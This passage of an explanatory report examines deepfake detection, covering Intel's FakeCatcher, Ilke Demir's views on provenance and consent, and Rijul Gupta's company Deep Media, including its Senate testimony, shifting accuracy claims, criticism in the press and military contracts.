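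Seibold and colleagues think such local patterns may still help. Their co-author Peter Eisert explained to BBC Science Focus that blood reaches different parts of the face at slightly different times, and genuine footage shows this lag. In a preliminary experiment, the team trained a detector on maps of local blood flow and reached an AUC of 0.874, well above chance but far from reliable. They used a subset of their own recordings, so the result may not carry over to compressed online video.

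Their remark about frequencies raises more doubt about FakeCatcher. A human heart normally beats between about 0.7 and 3 times a second. In one test in the 2019 paper, the software used only part of the frequency range to pick the genuine video from a pair. It was 88.5% accurate with frequencies from 1.05 to 3.04 cycles a second, which cover most heart rates, and 94.9% accurate with frequencies from 4.68 to 15. Even the lowest frequency in the second range would mean a heart beating 281 times a minute. Seibold and colleagues infer that detectors of this kind may be picking up noise and other artefacts instead of blood flow.

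Ciftci and colleagues had acknowledged part of this. They kept frequencies that a heart-rate monitor would discard, because traces of the generator showed up there. If the detector relies on those traces, it is more like Hive's approach than the banknote comparison suggests, and its trouble with unfamiliar videos is less surprising. The frequency test used pairs of videos and an early method, so it doesn't show how much the final network depends on the pulse. Running that network on the Berlin fakes would test this directly. Demir does not appear to have replied publicly to the study.

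### From Intel to Cauth AI

Demir trained in computer graphics at Purdue University and worked at Facebook, Pixar and Intel's 3D film studio before building Trusted Media, the Intel Labs research programme that included FakeCatcher. *Intel and Intel Labs Develop New AI Methods to Restore Trust* (Bair, 2022) introduced the programme's work in March 2022. That work included a gaze-based detector and another that tried to identify which generator had made a fake. Intel reported that the second was 93.39% accurate.

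Neither Demir nor Intel appears to have announced when she left. Her biography for the 2025 Open Source Forum covers her work at Intel and does not mention Cauth AI, which suggests that she left in 2025 or later. Speakers often reuse old biographies, though. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which lists her as Cauth AI's founder, describes the company as building "responsible AI platforms for the future of content". Cauth AI does not seem to have published a product description, a customer list or any accuracy figures, so it is unclear whether it sells a detector.

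FakeCatcher's status at Intel is also unclear. Intel said in 2022 that it had turned the research into a product, but a support page last reviewed in September 2023 refers interested buyers to Intel's public affairs team. Intel's *Trusted Media* demonstration page has no date or release information. Intel does not appear to have said whether it still supports the detector. In September 2025, Gen Digital released deepfake detection for PCs with Intel processors, but as a Norton product (Gen Digital, 2025).

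### Provenance, consent and the law

Demir has long doubted that detection will be enough. In *Exploring Deepfake Detection and the Erosion of Social Trust with Ilke Demir*, a Your AI Injection interview from her time at Intel, she said detection could be an "intermediate solution" and proposed provenance for the longer term. Eisert, whose team found that deepfakes can inherit a pulse from real footage, also expects proof that footage is unaltered to remain useful for longer than detection.

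Demir wants a record that follows a file from the camera to the viewer. She says synthetic media should also carry a record of which model made it, who built the model and what data the model was trained on. A film studio could then use a deepfake openly, and viewers could check where it came from. She has stressed that the technical standards should be open. She also told Pondering AI that her team was exploring ways to embed the record in the media itself, more like a watermark than an attached file.

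Intel helped found C2PA, and ORNL credits Demir with contributing to standards through it. Intel has acknowledged that some media will never go through certification. In her Oak Ridge keynote on fake satellite images, which propagandists have used in wartime, Demir argued for using detection alongside provenance and watermarking. FakeCatcher can't detect these images because it needs a face to measure. In 2023, she and Ciftci published a separate method for detecting such images, according to dblp's publication list, *Ilke Demir*.

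Consent is central to how Demir judges deepfakes. She often cites a documentary whose director used them, with the subjects' agreement, to hide the identities of persecuted LGBTQ people while preserving the facial expressions that blurring would have hidden. Her project My Face My Choice applies the idea to shared photographs, giving a synthetic face to anyone who does not want to appear. Seven face-recognition programs failed to identify the people behind the new faces 65% of the time on average.

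My Art My Choice is meant to protect artists from imitation by diffusion models, the type of generator behind many AI images. It changes a picture in ways that people can barely see but that disrupt attempts to imitate it with these models. The method cannot protect copies that AI companies have already collected. In Pondering AI's *GAI Detection and Protection w/ Ilke Demir*, Demir proposed that a record of ownership should survive training and generation. Companies could then see whose work had contributed to an image, which would make it easier to pay the artists.

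She is firmest about the developers of generators. She told Pondering AI that nobody should release a realistic generator of human bodies as open source and disclaim responsibility for its use. She said developers should know who is using their models and for what. That would be hard with an open-source model, which anyone can download and run privately. She did not say whether she wanted the law to enforce this duty or the industry to adopt it.

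Demir told Your AI Injection that she was not a legal expert, but hoped that laws against making and spreading deepfakes might slow them down even if they could not stop them. She did not endorse a particular bill in these interviews, and does not appear to have taken a public position on the NO FAKES Act, the Take It Down Act or the EU's labelling rules.

Demir has also taken part in policy discussions. She contributed to *DEEP FAKERY – An Action Plan*, a white paper from a workshop at the University of California, Los Angeles. Its authors included mathematicians, lawyers and social scientists. ORNL says she has also trained people abroad in generative AI for TechCamp, a US government programme, and joined policy conversations at the World Economic Forum. It does not say what she recommended there.

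## Rijul Gupta and Deep Media: the Senate testimony, the accuracy claims and the criticism

Deep Media made synthetic media before it sold detectors. Gupta founded the company in 2017 with Emma Brown because he wanted to talk to his extended family in Hindi, according to Tech Brew's *Meet the company working with the Air Force to detect deepfakes* (2022). Their product, DubSync, makes a person in a video appear to speak another language by translating the speech, synthesising a voice and animating the face to match. The company later used its generators to produce training data for detectors. In August 2023 it released a public detection service called DeepID.

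### Making fakes to train detectors

Deep Media's *Empowering Research with AI-Driven Media Forensics and Detection* (2023), a set of slides for a workshop at the US standards institute NIST, explains how DeepID handles a video:

1. Software splits the video into frames and extracts the sound.
2. It finds the faces and voices, transcribes the speech and works out who is speaking.
3. Face detectors look for visual artefacts, odd movements and inconsistent expressions, while voice detectors examine pitch and pronunciation.
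4. A "fusion algorithm" combines the detectors' outputs into one verdict, taking into account how confident each one is.
5. The user receives a report with the times of suspicious passages and the names of any people the system recognised.

The ensemble had three face detectors and three voice detectors. Deep Media had also built three detectors for AI-written text.

Hive and Clarity depend on samples of other people's fakes. Gupta called companies that work this way "very reactionary" in Tech Brew's *How this deepfake detection startup is working with the Pentagon* (2023). He said his own team read the research papers on new techniques for generating fakes and could see where the field was going. The team could then make fakes with a new technique and train on them before criminals had access to it. He later told the Senate that research advances typically take 6 to 12 months to reach ordinary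 users, so the team's head start could be substantial.

Training a detector on home-made fakes helps only if they resemble the ones that criminals make. Of the about 593,000 synthetic voice samples listed in the slides, Deep Media's own generator made 500,000 (84%), using only 25 speakers. A detector trained on this collection could become very good at recognising Deep Media's generator but remain mediocre at recognising others.

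The same problem affects a demonstration that helped the company win support from the Air Force Research Laboratory in 2022. Deep Media generated fakes and showed that its detectors caught them while other existing tools missed them. But only Deep Media could train on its generator's output. A fairer test would have used fakes from a generator that neither Deep Media nor its rivals had seen.

Deep Media's home-made data may also reduce racial bias in its detectors. Gupta told Tech Brew in 2022 that public datasets contained too few Black and Latino people and too many men, so detectors trained on them might pass fake videos of minorities as authentic. He said Deep Media's data was nearly balanced by race. Balanced data makes equal error rates across groups more likely, but confirming them requires testing each group separately.

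Selling both generators and detectors creates a conflict of interest. More convincing synthetic media increases the demand for detection, and a company that makes its own fakes can choose which ones its detectors have to catch. It might also hesitate to flag its dubbing customers' videos, though there is no evidence that Deep Media has done so. Hive, which also sells generative models, has a similar conflict.

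In a press release reproduced in AIwire's *DeepMedia Launches $1.25M Deepfake Detection Program with DOD* (2023), Deep Media described its generation services as "ethical-only" and promised to help the United States stay dominant in both generation and detection. One of the NIST slides lists "Offensive Information Warfare" among the Air Force's opportunities, without specifying what Deep Media would supply. Fabricated video is an obvious tool for such warfare.

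### Gupta's argument to the Senate

Gupta testified on 16 April 2024 at a hearing on election deepfakes held by the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In *Written Testimony of Rijul Gupta* (2024), he defined deepfakes as images, audio or video that AI has generated or manipulated in a way that may harm or mislead the public. He excluded text, arguing that the brain is uniquely vulnerable to false sights and sounds because they seem real.

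There is good reason to treat text separately, because a recording is evidence that something happened in a way that a written claim is not. But Gupta cited no research for his stronger statement about the brain. Excluding text also left out Deep Media's weakest product. Five months earlier, the company had referred to "deepfake text" in its slides and reported 85% accuracy for its text detection, far below its figures for faces and voices.

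A detector can estimate whether AI made a video, but not whether the video will mislead anyone. Because Gupta's definition refers to harm, an openly dubbed film would fall outside it, although a good detector should flag the film. A law that used his definition would therefore exempt most of DubSync's legitimate output, which a law on all synthetic media would cover. Harmful and legitimate uses are hard to distinguish in politics. One of Gupta's examples of a harmful election deepfake was Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, speaking Spanish, which is the kind of video DubSync makes.

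Gupta considered the liar's dividend the most alarming effect of deepfakes. "When anything could be fake, you don't know what's real anymore," he said at the hearing, according to Courthouse News. A reliable detector could help by supporting a genuine recording that a politician has dismissed as fake, but only if the public trusted the detector. Gupta told Tech Brew in 2023 that detecting deepfakes was technically possible, and that the harder problems were working at the scale of the platforms and getting people to believe the results.

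Senator Amy Klobuchar asked him in writing to explain why watermarking alone was not enough. The company replied in Deep Media's *Questions for the Record* (2024), which covers three methods:

- **Watermarks:** A deepfake algorithm can learn to remove a watermark, and compression can destroy a weak one. Watermarks also need widespread adoption to be useful.
- **Metadata:** Anyone can alter or delete the information attached to a file. Some genuine files never had any, so its absence does not prove that a file is fake.
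- **Cryptographic hashes:** A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. It changes when someone edits the file, but also when a website merely compresses it. Checking one requires a trusted database of fingerprints from authentic media.

These criticisms are sound, although the one about compression applies less to perceptual hashes, another type of fingerprint, designed to survive small changes. Deep Media concluded that only "Defense in Depth", a combination of methods, could make up for each one's weaknesses.

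Combining methods can greatly reduce the number of missed fakes. Suppose a watermark check misses half of all fakes, a detector misses a fifth, and the failures are unrelated. Only a tenth of the fakes would then get past both. In practice the failures are often related, because heavy compression can erase a watermark and also weaken the traces a detector uses. False positives can also add up, as they can with Clarity's many networks.

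The argument is lopsided because Deep Media explained to Klobuchar how three other methods fail but not how detectors fail. Gupta's testimony also favoured detection, which his company sells. He said that watermarks and metadata were insufficient, whereas detection platforms had "proven critical" and showed great promise even against the best deepfakes. He acknowledged that detectors must keep evolving, but gave no error rates and did not mention false positives. He knew about such errors, since he had told Tech Brew in 2022 that the worst thing would be to release a tool that called real media fake or fake media real.

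Gupta also called deepfakes a "clear market failure". One kind of market failure is a negative externality, a harm that falls on people outside a transaction. Someone who commissions a fake robocall pays very little for it, while the public can no longer trust a voice on the phone. The usual remedy is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it through a tax, a fine or legal liability.

Gupta asked for "smart regulation and industry collaboration" but did not choose among these remedies. He also did not say whether the people who spread deepfakes, the platforms or the developers of generators should be held responsible. The choice matters to his own business because requiring platforms to screen uploads would bring Deep Media customers, while liability for developers could fall on Deep Media itself.

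Gupta named no bill in his written testimony or written answers. Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Explores Deepfakes* (2024) lists three that Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, wanted to advance: the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, the NO FAKES Act and the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which concerned the law that shields online services from liability for what users post. Gupta's clearest recommendation for government was that the military and intelligence agencies should take an active part in detection. Deep Media was already selling to the military.

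### The accuracy figures

In August 2022 Gupta said Deep Media would not release its detectors until they were 99% accurate. The company has since given several accuracy figures. The May 2024 figure comes from a Washington Post article summarised in Best of AI's *Fooled by AI?* (2024), and the October 2024 figure comes from an article by Gupta that Edwards (2024) quotes. The last column assumes that 1% of files are fake and that the detector is equally accurate on real and fake files.

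| Date | Claimed accuracy | Alarms that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | about 95% on most synthetic faces, voices and aerial images | 16% |
| August 2023 | 99% on faces and voices | 50% |
| August 2023 | 95% on manipulated images | 16% |
| November 2023 | 98% on faces and 98% on voices | 33% |
| November 2023 | 85% on text | 5% |
| May 2024 | 99% on images, audio and video | 50% |
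| October 2024 | over 95% on images, audio and video | over 16% |

The figures are technically consistent, since "over 95%" includes 99% and the claims cover different kinds of media. But a 95% accurate detector makes five times as many errors as a 99% accurate one, and a buyer could not tell from these statements which to expect. Deep Media also seems to have relaxed its rule, because DeepID covered images when it came out in August 2023 and the company's figure for manipulated images was still 95%.

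Gupta wrote in October 2024 that the technology would never be 100% accurate, and called it a "force multiplier" for analysts. This claim is more modest and easier to defend, because an analyst can weigh the result against other evidence.

The November 2023 slides contain the most detail. They name some of the generators behind the training data, including ElevenLabs for voices and DeepFaceLab for faces, and give results for individual detectors. The three face detectors scored 94%, 96% and 99%, an average of 96.3%, but the slide lists the overall accuracy as 98% without showing how Deep Media calculated it. If 98% is the score of the whole ensemble, the combined detectors were less accurate than the best one alone.

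The slides break down the face results by four public research datasets: Celeb-DF, DeeperForensics, DFDC and FFIW. The first three are also listed as training data. Deep Media may well have kept the training and test files separate, as is normal practice, but the test would still be easy, and Chandra and colleagues found that academic datasets of this kind are out of date. In 2022 Gupta himself named DFDC and DeeperForensics among the datasets that can become obsolete within a few years, yet DFDC supplied about 40% of the face samples that the slides list by source.

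A voice detector could catch 98% of the fakes by recognising every voice from Deep Media's own generator and only 87% of the rest, if the test files had the same mix of sources as the listed training samples. The summary slide does not give the mix of sources in the test files or the share of files that were fake. It also reports only one accuracy figure per detector, without separating missed fakes from false positives.

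Deep Media tested its detectors on distorted recordings as well as clean files, and compared results for faces from 128 to 1,024 pixels across. It concluded that its face and voice detectors held up well, but that very low resolutions needed more work. That weakness matters for elections. Gupta told the Senate that crude fakes are highly effective at deceiving people on low-resolution phone screens.

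### The Washington Post's criticism

The Washington Post examined Deep Media and other detection companies in May 2024, a month after Gupta had praised one of the newspaper's journalists in his testimony for exposing deepfakes. According to Tech Times, the reporters looked at the LinkedIn profiles of Deep Media's staff and found that its only machine-learning engineer had earned an undergraduate degree in astrophysics two years earlier. They found no one with a doctorate and no AI specialists or forensic scientists.

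LinkedIn profiles can be incomplete, and the count apparently left out Gupta, who was a machine-learning engineer before he founded the company. A small team without doctorates can still build a good detector. The finding casts more doubt on Gupta's case for making his own fakes, which depended on keeping up with all the new research. One engineer would struggle to do that for images, audio, video and text while also maintaining the detectors.

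Wael Abd-Almageed, a deepfake researcher at Clemson University, objected that asking people to "trust me" does not work in science. This is the more serious criticism because it applies regardless of the staff's qualifications. Deep Media could answer it by submitting DeepID to a test on files the company has never seen and reporting missed fakes and false positives separately. It does not appear to have published such a test.

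Hany Farid, a forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, said he had spoken that month with four developers who claimed nearly perfect detection. The summary does not name them. Farid said start-ups can raise their scores by training a model on one set of deepfakes and then testing it on fakes of the same kind. His description fits part of Deep Media's face testing, because its training and test datasets overlap.

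Farid has a commercial interest too. His company, Get Real Labs, competes with Deep Media and combines machine learning with other evidence, including shadows, geometry, compression settings and reverse image searches. Criticism of detectors that rely on machine learning alone helps sell that approach. But the published tests on unfamiliar material support Farid's main point, and he was also cautious about his own product, saying the science was not yet good enough to give customers a single final answer.

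Neither summary of the Post's article includes a reply from Gupta.

### The $25 million agreement and the public contracts

Reported values for Deep Media's government work differ by more than a factor of ten. Decrypt, a technology news site, reported a $25 million contract with the Defense Department. The company's November 2023 slides list a "$25M CRADA" with the Air Force Research Laboratory. According to Best of AI, the Post counted at least five military contracts since late 2022, worth nearly $2 million in total. Tech Times reported a total of over $2 million for the same contracts.

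A CRADA is a cooperative research and development agreement between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. The laboratory can contribute staff, facilities, equipment or intellectual property, "but not funds", according to the Department of the Air Force's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement*. The partner can contribute the same things and can also pay the laboratory. The department says a CRADA is neither a procurement contract nor a grant.

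The laboratory therefore could not have paid Deep Media $25 million under a CRADA, and it is a mistake to describe the agreement as a $25 million contract. The figure may be an estimate of what the two sides would contribute in staff time, data and equipment, but the slides do not explain it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's own published account of working with Deep Media gives no dollar value and does not use the term CRADA. Access to military researchers and data could still be valuable to a small company, and being chosen as a partner lends it credibility.

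Most of the traceable money came through the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which pays small companies to develop technology that government agencies may want. Deep Media announced two first-phase Air Force awards together worth $150,000, according to Defense Daily's *San Francisco-Based Firm Announces DoD SBIR Contracts for Deep Fake Detection*. In May 2023 it announced a second-phase award of $1.25 million to build its face and voice detectors into Defense Department software. If the first two awards date from late 2022, the three account for $1.4 million of the Post's total. On that evidence, Deep Media's military income by spring 2024 was a little below the $2.4 million that Biometric Update reported for Hive's contract later that year.

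Deep Media later won a larger, second-phase award from the Army. HigherGov's copy of the federal contract record, *W5170125C0059* (2025), lists it at $1,499,979, running from 10 January 2025 to 10 July 2026. Five companies had bid. The record describes the work only as "Phase II award", so it is unclear what the Army bought. The award suggests that the Army wanted further development, but it does not establish how accurate the product is.

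The Army contract is the clearest public sign of what Deep Media did in 2025 and 2026. In November 2025, the latest items on the company's *Press* page appeared to date from 2024. They included the release of a deepfake dataset and an analysis that found no match between Scarlett Johansson's voice and OpenAI's Sky voice. Gupta appears to have made no major policy statement since his Senate testimony, and Deep Media appears to have announced neither the results of the Army work nor a follow-on contract.
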